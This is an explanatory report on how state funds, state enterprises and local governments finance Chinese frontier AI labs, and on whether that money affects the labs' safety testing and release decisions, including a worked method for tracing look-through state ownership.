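# State financing of Chinese AI labs and its effect on risk-taking and safety practice

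## Background: the labs, the kinds of state money and two meanings of risk

State financing of Chinese AI labs, the companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, comes from government budgets, government investment funds, state-owned companies and the national pension fund. Foreign venture investors, most of whom raised their money in US dollars, used to supply much of the capital for Chinese technology start-ups. They began to pull back after 2018, and by 2024 most of the new money entering Chinese venture funds came from the state, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

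An investor with influence over a lab might affect how thoroughly it tests its models, what it publishes about their dangers and when it releases them. The labs clearly have new investors, but it is much less clear whether those investors affect any of these decisions.

### The labs

"Lab" is the industry's word for a company that trains its own large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The most capable of these are called frontier models. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traces ownership through Chinese corporate filings, identifies five independent developers that have moved ahead of the rest since 2023.

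Liang Wenfeng founded the Hangzhou lab DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it from High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. DeepSeek took in outside investors in June 2026 and again that autumn. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts its value after the second round at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded it in 2023. According to a Chinese press report cited in Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, the company had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong stock listing by early September 2026.

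Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the oldest of the five. It grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department in 2019 and does much of its business with government bodies and companies that want to run models on their own machines. MiniMax, which Yan Junjie co-founded in Shanghai in 2021, relies on consumers and foreign customers. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026. StepFun, also based in Shanghai, was founded in 2023 and is led by Jiang Daxin, who came from Microsoft. It builds its models into phones and cars, more than 42 million by its own count. These descriptions of the companies' strategies draw on DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), a column on StepFun's plans to list.

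Four much larger groups also train frontier models: Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing company (Qwen); Tencent, the messaging and games company (Hunyuan); ByteDance, the owner of TikTok (Doubao); and Baidu, the search company (Ernie). They can fund AI from their established businesses, so a new outside shareholder should matter less to them, which makes them a useful comparison. However, WireScreen found that Tencent has invested in all five independents and Alibaba in three, so a good deal of the independents' private money comes from their competitors.

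Several Chinese labs release models with open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and publishing them lets anyone download and adapt the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), Moonshot said that the model beat every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on overall capability. Running a model that size takes powerful hardware, but anyone who has it can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the lab cannot recall the weights. A lab can still fix a mistake found after launch if the model stays on its own servers, but with open weights, most of the safety work has to happen before release.

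### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is a partnership with an end date. The limited partners, who might be pension funds, universities, companies or rich families, supply the money and take the gains or losses. The general partner, or manager, decides what to buy and handles the daily business. The manager buys stakes in young companies, waits for them to grow, and has to turn the stakes back into cash before the partnership ends. Funds in the United States commonly last ten years, while Wang notes that Chinese funds tend to be shorter.

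The fund gets its cash through an exit, either by selling its stake to another company or investor, or by selling its shares on a stock exchange after the start-up lists. Whether a lab that loses money every year can list depends heavily on what the exchange will accept. In June 2026 the Shanghai exchange clarified its listing path for "high-quality" AI firms that do not yet have "a certain scale of revenue" (Shen, 2026, *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*).

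Venture investors can tolerate many failures because one large success can more than cover the losses. Suppose a hypothetical fund of 1 billion yuan invests 100 million in each of ten companies. Seven go bankrupt, two return exactly what the fund invested, and one returns twenty times its stake. The fund collects 2.2 billion yuan. If the manager keeps a fifth of the 1.2 billion profit, which is a customary share, the limited partners receive 1.96 billion, almost double their money. The manager worries more about missing the one winner, or still holding it when the fund's term ends and finding no buyer.

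### One yuan's journey through a guidance fund

A government guidance fund uses this partnership form but has a dual mandate, which Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) describe in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* as earning a return and directing money toward industries that the state wants to grow. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) traces these funds back to 2005. According to RIETI's *China in Transition*, they usually run for 10 to 20 years, which is long by venture capital standards.

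The government sponsor normally supplies only part of the money. Most of the funds that Luong and colleagues studied aimed to raise 70 to 80 percent from other investors, and sponsors sometimes gave up their own returns or covered other investors' losses to attract them. Chinese documents call the outside money "social capital", which is easy to misread as private capital. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, uses the term throughout its guidelines for government investment funds, and the English translators note that it includes money from state-owned enterprises and state banks. A fund could therefore be 75 percent social capital and contain no private money, if a city put up a quarter and a state bank and a state steelmaker put up the rest.

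The national venture capital guidance fund is the clearest case to follow. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, and the Ministry of Finance launched it on December 26, 2025, with 100 billion yuan of central government money. The money goes first to the national fund company, at the top of a three-tier structure, and then to three regional funds, which cover the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong.

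Local governments, centrally owned state enterprises, financial institutions and private investors are also invited to contribute, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). Zhu (2025), in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, gives the target as 1 trillion yuan in total, so about nine other yuan should eventually join each yuan from the state. The regional fund then invests in a sub-fund, one of more than 600 that officials expect. Wang says that private venture firms typically run these sub-funds, and this is the first stage at which anyone chooses a company. Suppose the sub-fund's manager picks a chip designer in Suzhou and buys 5 percent of it. Only the sub-fund's name is added to the designer's shareholder register. If the designer later lists, the proceeds go back up the chain.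 If it fails, the Ministry of Finance has already said that the fund is there to absorb early-stage risk, like an "angel investor".

So the government sets the direction, and a professional several steps away chooses the investments. Officials told Xinhua that at least 70 percent of the capital will go to seed-stage and early-stage firms, that the fund will last 20 years, and that it will not oblige companies to reinvest in a particular place. Wang argues, however, that a 20-year horizon at the top of the chain often shrinks to three to five years at the bottom.

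The national fund will not invest directly in DeepSeek or any other leading lab. It favours companies worth less than 500 million yuan and caps a single investment at 50 million yuan, according to Caixin Global (2025). DeepSeek is worth more than 1,200 times that valuation limit. News coverage that treats the fund as a source of money for the frontier labs is therefore wrong. However, state money also reaches leading labs through layers of intermediaries, as it does in the national fund. WireScreen found that eighteen government bodies together held 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing operating company, though none was among its thirteen direct shareholders.

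### Who the state investor is

The state money that does reach the labs comes from investors with quite different motives. Even among guidance funds, the sponsor matters. The official trial rules, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), distinguish national funds, which have the State Council's approval and money from the central budget, from local funds, which draw on a local budget. A provincial or city government that pays into a fund tends to want local benefits in return.

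That pull is strongest for city investment companies, which municipal or district governments own and which can invest directly, with no outside partner to satisfy. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* describes one of the best known, E-Town Capital, the investment arm of a development zone in Beijing. Six months after its launch in 2009, it put 370,000 square meters of land into a display panel factory. By 2015 it had sold its stake and recovered 5 billion yuan, and the suppliers that followed the factory had stayed. Beijing's Haidian district, home to Tsinghua, owns a similar company whose direct investments include Zhipu. In Shanghai, city investment vehicles joined StepFun's January 2026 funding round. An adviser who works with such investors told KrASIA that they factor in jobs, taxes and local output. The categories overlap, since the Haidian company also runs guidance funds.

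State-owned enterprises have their own commercial interests. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that China Mobile, a state-owned telephone operator, took part in Moonshot's May 2026 financing. China Mobile and its rival China Telecom also appear in the registration records for DeepSeek's second round. Both operators sell cloud computing, so they plausibly hope to host or resell the models as well as profit from the shares, though this is only a guess.

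The largest public holder behind Moonshot, the National Council for Social Security Fund, is a different kind of investor. It manages a reserve for China's future pension costs, and WireScreen traced 7.4 percent of the Beijing company to it. The State Council wants more of the reserve's money in government investment funds because it can wait a long time for a return. The reserve's stake in Moonshot is held through a fund or partnership, so someone else probably chose the investment. The pension reserve seems less likely to call Yang Zhilin about a release date than a city that has just provided an office building, a difference that a single figure for "state ownership" doesn't show.

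### Two meanings of risk

Writers on Chinese venture capital often debate whether state investors take enough risk. Luong and colleagues found that many guidance funds were weak partly because their managers avoided risk. In 2025, the State Council tried to encourage more risk-taking through guidelines that say evaluators should tolerate normal investment losses and stop judging a fund by one project or one year. Managers who did their checks properly should not be blamed. All of this concerns financial risk appetite, which is how much chance of losing money an investor or company will accept. Even the guidelines' opening provisions on preventing risk deal with improper transactions, hidden local debt and false accounts.

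Safety risk tolerance is how much chance of harm to other people a lab accepts when it trains or releases a model. It is different from tolerance for financial risk. Whether public funders are patient or reckless with their money does not, on its own, show how careful the labs they fund are about safety.

Suppose an AI lab discovers, three weeks before a launch, that its new model gives usable help with growing a dangerous virus, and that a fix will take four months. Its main investor is a district government fund that expects half its companies to fail and will punish nobody when they do. But the fund's contract forbids any release until an outside tester has signed off, so the lab waits. If the main investor were instead a private fund that had never asked about such dangers and could demand its money back with interest unless the lab listed on a stock exchange by spring, the lab might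 launch on schedule. The district fund accepts financial risk but limits the risk of harm, while the private fund does the opposite. This difference doesn't depend on whether the investor is public or private. The private fund could have required outside testing, and the district fund could have insisted on a launch in time for the city's trade fair.

The example also shows how the two kinds of risk are linked. The private fund does not want a virus released, but the lab is still under pressure to meet the fund's deadline. Financial terms can change a safety decision even when nobody at the investor has an opinion about safety, and this may well be the more likely way for funding to affect safety at Chinese labs.

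### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese has one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for what English divides into safety and security. Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. Translators have to choose between the two English words, and the choice can mislead. In the English version of the State Council guidelines, industry funds are to improve the "resilience and safety" of supply chains. The worry there is plainly that foreigners will cut off supplies, and most English writers would have used "security". When a Chinese lab or official promises AI *anquan*, they could mean protection against runaway systems, hackers, or forbidden political content.

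Frontier safety is work on severe harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, or people losing control of the system. Content security means keeping a model's output within Chinese political and legal limits. The interim rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion of the state.

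A model can do well on content security and badly on frontier safety. For example, it might decline every question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests but explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily. A model that answered the Tiananmen questions but refused to help with the pathogen would get its maker into trouble with Beijing, though it might be safer for everybody else. Both kinds of work use refusal training and hostile test questions, so a lab that has developed these tools for one could use them for the other, but whether it has done so needs checking. The distinction is particularly relevant to state investors, because an official whose fund backs a lab has an obvious personal reason to fear a political scandal and no equally obvious reason to ask about pathogens.

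### What would have to be true

A change of investor would change a lab's testing, disclosure or release decisions only if the new investor had different aims from the old one, either about harm itself or about deadlines and targets that affect it. The new investor would also need a way to influence the lab, such as a vote, a board seat, a contract term or the lab's hope of more money and government business later. Outside investors can have very little formal power. On the reported terms of DeepSeek's June 2026 round, commercial investors took units without votes, and the only outside voting stake was a national AI fund's 0.28 percent, against 81.6 percent for Liang.

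For state money to have changed a lab's behaviour, the lab must have done something it would not have done anyway. This condition is hard to meet because the law already requires some testing, customers ask for more, and founders have their own views. A state fund might pick labs that were already careful, in which case its money would not have caused their caution. The lab's investors must also have changed by enough to matter, and the general withdrawal of foreign money from China does not show that this happened at any one of the five labs.

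## Establishing how far state money has replaced foreign money

Wang gives three figures for the shift from foreign to state money in Chinese venture capital. Deals that included a foreign investor made up 54.8 percent of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 and roughly 20 percent in 2023. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14 percent of new venture capital in 2021 and barely 1 percent by early 2025. State-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new limited-partner money in 2024. These figures measure different things, and all of them cover the whole venture market, not just AI labs.

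### What the headline figures count

The deal-value figure counts the full value of any funding round that includes a foreign investor. If a Singapore fund puts $20 million into a $1 billion round, the whole $1 billion counts as a deal with foreign participation. Databases often list a round's investors and the total raised, but not how much each investor paid. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists this as a limitation of its own investment figures.

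A few giant rounds can change the dollar figure a lot, and some took place in 2018. *Examining US Investments in China* (Navas and Gao, 2023) reports that American investors joined Ant Group's $14 billion round that year. That round equals about 11 percent of the $126.4 billion in venture deals that *2024 Greater China Private Capital Breakdown* (Gao, 2024) reports for 2018. The number of Chinese deals with American investors peaked three years later than the dollar value, rising from 814 in 2018 to 1,081 in 2021 before falling to 595 in 2022. In the first half of 2024, foreign investors took part in 7.3 percent of deals, which made up 16.9 percent of total deal value.

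The dollar-fund figure sorts funds by currency, which is only a rough guide to where the investors live. Navas and Gao point out that some managers set up dollar funds with hardly any American backers, because a dollar fund makes it easier to bring in overseas investors later and to list abroad. Sorting by the origin of the capital gives a similar result for recent years. Kwan reports in *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital* that foreign capital fell from 91 percent of the money raised in 2006 to 2 percent in 2025. Kwan dates the foreign lead to the years before the mid-2010s, before any of the five labs existed.

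Estimates of the state's share roughly agree. Wang's figure for 2024 is 82 percent. Zhizhong, China Merchants Bank and Cailianshe's *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025) gives 88.8 percent, based on institutions' commitments to private equity funds of every kind. Government funds and local state investors account for more than half of all commitments, and state-controlled banks, insurers and companies make up the rest of the state's share. For 2023, the same report gives 85.7 percent, while Caixin Global's *Impatient State Investors Hamstring Drive for Patient Capital to Lead Growth* (2024) gives 77.8 percent. Differences of a few points may only reflect who compiled the figures.

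The totals behind those percentages suggest that the state's share rose because other investors cut back more than the state did. Zhizhong, China Merchants Bank and Cailianshe put the state's share at already 80.3 percent in 2020, when institutions committed 2.07 trillion yuan. By 2024 the total had dropped to 1.28 trillion. Multiplying each year's total by the state's share shows that state commitments fell by about a third, from about 1.66 trillion yuan to 1.13 trillion, while everyone else's fell by about two-thirds, from about 408 billion to 143 billion.

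The change can still be drastic for a single manager. Dingxing Quantum, Jin Yuhang's firm in Sichuan, invests in AI and semiconductors and used to raise money mostly from private investors. Jin told Caixin Global (*Venture Capital in China flounders as state takes over*, 2025) that 90 percent of the firm's limited partners now represent state-owned capital, and that the job had come to feel like being "the Minister of Investment Promotion".

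Figures like these normally count commitments, the sums that limited partners have agreed to invest. The fund manager calls in this money over several years, and some of it may never arrive. Kwan mentions reports of disputes over commitments to local guidance funds that investors failed to honour. Fund targets are an even less reliable measure of the money received. CSET cites 2,107 guidance funds that had raised 6.51 trillion yuan against a combined target of 12.84 trillion.

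A single large commitment can also distort the figures for a short period. TMTPost's *China's Private Equity Market Sees Strategic Shift* reports that government investors supplied 418.8 billion of the 567.4 billion yuan that institutions committed in the first quarter of 2025, or 74 percent. One semiconductor fund accounted for 224 billion yuan of the government money. Without it, the government share would have been about 57 percent.

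### AI on its own

In AI alone, deals with foreign investors made up only 9 to 10 percent of deal value at their peak between 2018 and 2021, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026). The share fell to 3.7 percent in 2023 and recovered to 7.1 percent in 2025. It was 21.6 percent for 2026 up to April 12, although foreign investors joined just 2.9 percent of the deals. Total deal value in that period was $9.1 billion, so one $2 billion round with a single foreign participant would be enough to produce the jump.

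A peak foreign share of 10 percent in AI is hard to reconcile with 54.8 percent across the whole market. The more likely explanation, at least in part, is that the two series define a foreign investor differently, though AI start-ups may never have relied on foreigners as heavily as the internet companies did. HongShan, a venture firm that holds stakes in four of the five labs, was the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia until 2023. An analyst could reasonably count it as Chinese even where the money came from an American pension fund.

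State participation in AI has grown. Tng and George count fewer than ten AI deals a year with government-linked investors before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, out of 1,013 AI deals that year. That is about one deal in seven, far below 82 or 88.8 percent. The percentages do not conflict, because a private manager may invest a city's money. KrASIA reports that state-backed industrial funds in Beijing and Shanghai now lead the shareholder lists of AI companies, which dollar funds once dominated.

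This evidence needs some caution because even the size of the market is uncertain. Tng and George put AI venture investment at $10.5 billion for 2025, whereas Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) reports more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) for the first six months of 2026. The two figures surely measure different things. Tng and George also list a $700 million DeepSeek round in August 2025, nine months before news reports described the company as taking its first outside money.

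"Replacement" often misdescribes how the five labs' funding changed. DeepSeek had no foreign venture investors, because Liang's hedge fund paid for it. Moonshot and StepFun, like DeepSeek, were founded in 2023, when the foreign share of the wider market had already fallen to about a fifth, and only Zhipu and MiniMax are older. Much of the new money also came from Chinese technology companies. Preqin, a data provider, credited both technology corporations and state-backed funds with filling the gap left by foreign investors, which fits Tencent's presence in all five labs.

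### Why the money left

Chinese private investors retreated at about the same time as foreign ones. Chinese banks used to sell savers wealth-management products and pass part of the money to venture funds. Wang describes these products as the largest source of domestic private funding and says new asset-management rules in 2018 restricted them.

The technology crackdown followed in 2021. Regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour, and the campaign spread to Tencent and the delivery company Meituan. Regulators also opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company DiDi as it listed in New York. DiDi's apps disappeared from Chinese app stores, and the company eventually delisted.

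Chinese companies also faced removal from American exchanges under the US Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, because of a dispute over auditing standards. Navas and Gao count about 18 Chinese start-ups a year listing in the United States from 2018 to 2021, and three in 2022. Dollar funds have to return cash by a fixed date, so losing their usual way to cash out was probably reason enough to stop investing. Gao also reports that foreign investors' biggest worry was whether they could get their gains out of China.

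President Biden signed the order restricting American investment in Chinese technology in August 2023, and it took effect in January 2025. It prohibits some investments in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum companies and requires investors to notify the government of others, so news reports that call it a ban overstate it. Wang says that many international firms separated from their Chinese businesses or withdrew before the order took effect.

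American investors' retreat from Chinese venture funds was already well advanced when Biden signed the order in 2023, and the order sped it up. American limited partners made 107 commitments to these funds in 2018 and only 31 in 2022. Beijing was still trying to attract foreign investors. In March 2024, ten Chinese ministries issued measures that promised foreign venture funds the same treatment as domestic ones and encouraged them to set up funds with government guidance funds, as Han Kun's *私募基金 2024* (2025) explains.

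These causes complicate any comparison of labs before and after the change in investors. In the years when state money came in, China also introduced new data laws and the 2023 rules on generative AI, and regulators showed what they could do to a founder who displeased them. A lab that became more cautious in 2023 might have been reacting to any of these.

### The national funds

Local governments supply much of the state's venture money, but the central government has also set up several very large funds. The oldest is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which invests in semiconductors. The dates, sizes and mandates below come from Wang. The sponsors and target of the 2025 venture fund are those given earlier.

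| Fund | Launch | Size | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip manufacturing, equipment and materials |
| Big Fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Continued investment in the chip supply chain |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Early-stage companies across the AI supply chain |
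| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion yuan from the centre, 1 trillion targeted | Early-stage companies in priority technologies |

Adding the funds' sizes together would count some money twice, because the AI fund took part of its money from the third phase of the Big Fund. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance set up the AI fund days after Washington tightened chip export controls. It can invest in areas from computing power and data to robots and self-driving cars, so model developers compete for its money with many other kinds of company. It is probably the national fund that holds 0.28 percent of DeepSeek.

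The fund is also smaller than the amount one leading lab is raising. Its 60 billion yuan was worth $8.2 billion at launch, while *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek alone was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026. Even so, *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (Yap, 2026) estimates that Chinese AI start-ups have access to only about a tenth of the money available to their American rivals. No state fund could finance the frontier labs alone, and a lab that needs this much capital has a reason to accept it from almost anyone.

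### Manus and American money

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or analysing financial data. It is not a frontier lab, but its sale became the main test of how much foreign money Beijing would allow. The company moved its team to Singapore in mid-2025 and closed most of its Chinese operations. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026, and on April 27 the national planning agency ordered the parties to cancel the deal. This chronology comes from China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026).

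Meta cut its ties with Manus in June, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. *Efter stoppad Meta-affär* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that the founders and earlier investors had bought it back. On October 8 Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HSG (HongShan) and ZhenFund joined (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026). None of the named investors is a government fund. Beijing had removed a foreign owner without buying a share, so a small state stake does not imply that a company is free of state control.

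Three days before the order, Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the planning agency and other regulators had told several private technology firms to reject American money unless the government explicitly approved it. The report relied on anonymous sources and named Moonshot as one of the firms. Lazarus's *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (2026) also names StepFun and ByteDance.

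The planning agency's spokesperson, Li Chao, denied this in May, telling reporters, "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment," according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Li added that foreign investment must comply with Chinese law and not harm national security.

The denial could be true even if the reported guidance was issued. The agency denied ever requiring companies to refuse foreign investment, while the guidance reportedly told them to get approval before taking American money. The agency also had a motive to play the matter down, since the Manus order had alarmed start-ups and foreign businesses. Some guidance of this kind probably was issued, but no text has been published, so outsiders cannot tell how binding it was or whether it still applies. Moonshot's next financing, in May, included the state-owned operator China Mobile. That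 fits the reported guidance, though Moonshot might have wanted China Mobile's money anyway.

Some foreign money remains. China Daily's *Dollar funds driving China VC charge* reports that at least six established Chinese venture firms were raising more than $2 billion in new dollar funds in July 2025. By November 2026, foreign investment in Chinese technology was moving from offshore dollar funds to partnerships with local government funds, according to Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* (2026). A lab backed by one of these partnerships would receive foreign and state money from the same investor.

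### Offshore companies and the Hong Kong listings

Foreign funds have usually invested in Chinese start-ups by buying shares in a holding company that the founders set up in the Cayman Islands. The holding company owns a Hong Kong company, which has a subsidiary on the mainland.

Where Chinese law limits foreign ownership, that subsidiary controls the business through contracts rather than shares. It signs them with the Chinese company that holds the licences and employs the staff, and they cover loans, services and the use of shareholders' votes. The contracts pass profits and control up to the Cayman company. Kwan credits this arrangement, known as a variable interest entity, with making foreign investment in Alibaba and Tencent possible.

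Most of the five labs began with roughly this two-layer structure. According to WireScreen, venture investors hold their shares in the offshore company, whose shareholder register is generally not public, while domestic shareholders, including government bodies, hold theirs in the Chinese operating company. Government bodies' 18.1 percent stake in Moonshot's Beijing company is therefore not an 18.1 percent stake in the whole Moonshot group. Anyone who reads only Chinese filings will see the state investment but may miss the foreign investment entirely.

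Some labs are now removing their offshore holding companies. WireScreen attributes this to regulatory pressure on holding companies registered abroad. StepFun did so in April 2026 as it prepared for a Hong Kong listing, and Moonshot was reportedly considering the same. Zhipu listed as a company incorporated in mainland China. Only MiniMax keeps its parent abroad. When a lab removes its offshore parent, its foreign investors generally have to exchange their shares for a stake in the mainland company or sell them. If they exchange them, the state's percentage of the mainland company can fall even though no state investor has sold anything.

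Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, and raised $558.7 million. MiniMax listed the next day and raised $619 million. Two chip designers listed within the same eight days, and the four companies raised $2.4 billion in total. Tng and George attribute the cluster of listings to faster approvals in Hong Kong, political pressure that steered Chinese companies away from New York, and a recovery in share prices.

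A stock market listing also lets a lab raise money from many shareholders, who may live anywhere. In July 2026, MiniMax raised a further HK$16 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds, more than three times what it had raised in January. Because a listed lab can return to the market for money, it may depend less on any one fund, whether that fund is backed by a city or by a Californian firm.

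### What foreign investors asked for

Foreign investors leaving could have removed a safety requirement only if they had imposed one. Contracts between venture funds and these labs are mostly private, so the evidence on whether they did is indirect and describes investors in general more than the backers of any particular lab.

The limited evidence suggests that foreign investors were mainly interested in financial returns. Navas and Gao describe American limited partners as "purely driven by financial returns" and contrast them with Chinese government investors, who also have policy aims. Kwan lists the practices that foreign funds brought to China: paying out investments in stages, protecting investors through preferred shares, taking part in management and planning for an overseas listing. A fund that invests in stages could withhold the next payment until a company runs safety tests,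 but neither account mentions anyone doing this.

Safety conditions do not seem to be a standard term in the contracts between funds and their investors. Han Kun's *汉坤2024年度基金募集项目数据分析报告* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the funds it helped to raise, sorts their features and terms under 21 headings, from management fees to the removal of the manager, and none concerns the safety of what the fund's companies make. A safety condition could still appear in a side letter, a separate agreement with one investor.

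Foreign investors did care about some kinds of risk. Gao reports that Chinese venture firms with a presence in North America tended to avoid sensitive areas such as national security technology, and that their American backers supported this caution. These investors worried about political and legal trouble for themselves. Such an investor might refuse to back a lab, but has little reason to ask whether its model helps people make pathogens.

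The timing also makes it unlikely that the departure of foreign investors removed a safety requirement. Most of the fall in foreign participation came between 2018 and 2023, before DeepSeek, Moonshot or StepFun had a frontier model to test. An investor who left in 2021 cannot have taken away a requirement to test frontier models, because its companies had not yet built any.

The loss of foreign investors' informal influence is more plausible. Wang quotes the American government's argument that investors bring managerial help and networks as well as cash, and Kwan warns that Chinese start-ups may drift from international best practice without them. For example, a partner at a foreign fund might have told a founder that overseas customers expected a published safety evaluation, even if no contract required one. But neither Wang nor Kwan is writing about AI safety, and a lab such as MiniMax,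 which sells heavily abroad, can learn this directly from its customers.

Stock exchanges treat harm as a risk to shareholders. A Hong Kong prospectus must describe material risks to the business, including a model's possible use in cyberattacks if that could lead to lawsuits or a ban in an important market. Disclosing the risk does not oblige the lab to test for it or delay a release. The Zhipu and MiniMax prospectuses are still the best public source on what earlier investors obtained, because prospectuses usually summarise the special rights those investors held before the listing. Any right to block a model's release or see its safety tests should appear there, alongside the vetoes over new shares.

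## Tracing state money through a lab's shareholders

Market totals don't show how much of a particular lab the state owns, and the lab's own list of shareholders often doesn't either. Liang Sumin, a partner at Inno Investment Bank, told KrASIA that only 20 to 30 percent of state capital used to go directly into start-ups. The rest passed through guidance funds and parent funds, which invest in other funds, although direct investment is now growing. Founders often deal with a local investment office without knowing which treasury or agency supplies the money.

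Calculating look-through ownership avoids this problem by tracing each shareholder back through funds and partnerships to the people, private companies or government bodies that ultimately own it.

### The procedure

1. Identify the Chinese operating company. Its legal name often has nothing to do with the brand, so the 18-character code that every Chinese company has is a safer search term. Moonshot's is 91110108MACG2KBH8F, which belongs to Beijing Moonshot AI Co., Ltd.
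2. Read its register, which lists the direct shareholders and their percentages. The government's online company registry publishes these records, and data services such as Tianyancha and Qichacha make them easier to search.
3. Follow each fund or partnership to its own investors, and repeat until every path ends at a person, a private company or a government body. Stop at the first government body, because going on from a district office to the city above it would count the same shares again.
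4. Multiply the percentages along each path.
5. Add up the paths that end at government bodies.
6. Date the result. The date that matters is when each register in the chain last changed, which may be months before the search.

### An invented example

A hypothetical lab has three direct shareholders. The founder owns 60 percent, River Fund owns 25 percent and Hill Fund owns 15 percent. A private insurer supplied 60 percent of River Fund's money, and a fund of funds supplied the other 40. A city finance bureau holds 80 percent of the fund of funds, and a private company holds 20 percent. The same bureau also invested directly in Hill Fund and holds 20 percent of it, while rich families hold the rest.

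Two paths lead from the lab to the finance bureau. The path through River Fund has three layers and gives the bureau 25% × 40% × 80%, or 8 percent, of the lab. The path through Hill Fund gives it 15% × 20%, or 3 percent. The city's look-through stake is therefore 11 percent.

Now suppose the analyst cannot find out who owns the fund of funds. Leaving it out as though it were private gives 3 percent, and counting all of it as government money gives 13 percent. The honest answer is that the city has at least 3 percent and that the ownership of another 10 percent is unknown. Other shortcuts go further wrong:

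| What the analyst does | State share of the lab |
|---|---|
| Reads only the direct register | 0% |
| Treats the fund of funds as private | 3% |
| Follows every layer | 11% |
| Treats the fund of funds as wholly governmental | 13% |
| Counts the whole stake of any fund with state money in it | 40% |

News stories that call a lab's investors "state-backed" can easily leave readers with something like the 40 percent figure. The 13 percent figure is useful for analyzing control. A city that owns 80 percent of a fund of funds can presumably tell it what to do, so an analyst might count the fund's whole stake. The 11 percent figure is roughly the part of any gain or loss in the lab's value that would reach the city, before the fund managers take their share of the profits.

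### Moonshot AI

WireScreen traced the ownership of Moonshot's Beijing company on August 6, 2026. None of the company's thirteen direct shareholders was a government body. They were Yang Zhilin with 51.8 percent, a growth fund with 11.8 percent, a technology-innovation fund with 4 percent, a Tencent investment vehicle, and nine other individuals and partnerships. Behind these shareholders, WireScreen found more than thirty ultimate owners, including the eighteen government bodies that together held 18.1 percent.

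The national pension fund's 7.4 percent was by far the largest of these stakes. Shenzhen's finance bureau had 2.7 percent. The State Council's State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which owns the big central state enterprises, had 1.3 percent. The city government of Yangzhou had 1 percent and Shanghai's own SASAC had 0.8 percent. The other thirteen bodies, all provincial, city or district offices, had between 0.1 and 0.6 percent each. Yang owns more than half of the company, and the government bodies' combined 18.1 percent is almost two-fifths of the rest.

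WireScreen sells ownership data to customers who want to learn about state ties they could not see themselves, which gives it a commercial reason to make hidden state money sound dramatic. Its figures are at least consistent with each other. The five largest government stakes add up to 13.2 percent, which leaves 4.9 percent for the other thirteen, or a little under 0.4 percent each on average. The growth fund and the technology-innovation fund together own 15.8 percent. Even if governments had supplied all the money in both, at least 2.3 points of the 18.1 percent total would have to come through other shareholders, so one or two funds cannot account for all the state money. This consistency does not prove the total, which is WireScreen's calculation and does not appear in any filing. It would be worth rebuilding the largest ownership paths from the registry before relying heavily on it.

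WireScreen also records 4.5 percent for state enterprises and 3.6 percent for guidance funds, and says it never adds these to the 18.1 percent. It leaves out another 1.8 percent held by state-linked insurers. The four figures add up to 28 percent, but that total probably counts some shares twice. If a finance bureau is the main investor in a guidance fund, for example, the fund's stake and the bureau's stake may be the same shares, counted at two points in one chain of ownership. On a broad definition of state money, then, WireScreen's records support a figure between 18.1 and 28 percent.

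### Did the tracing include the May investors?

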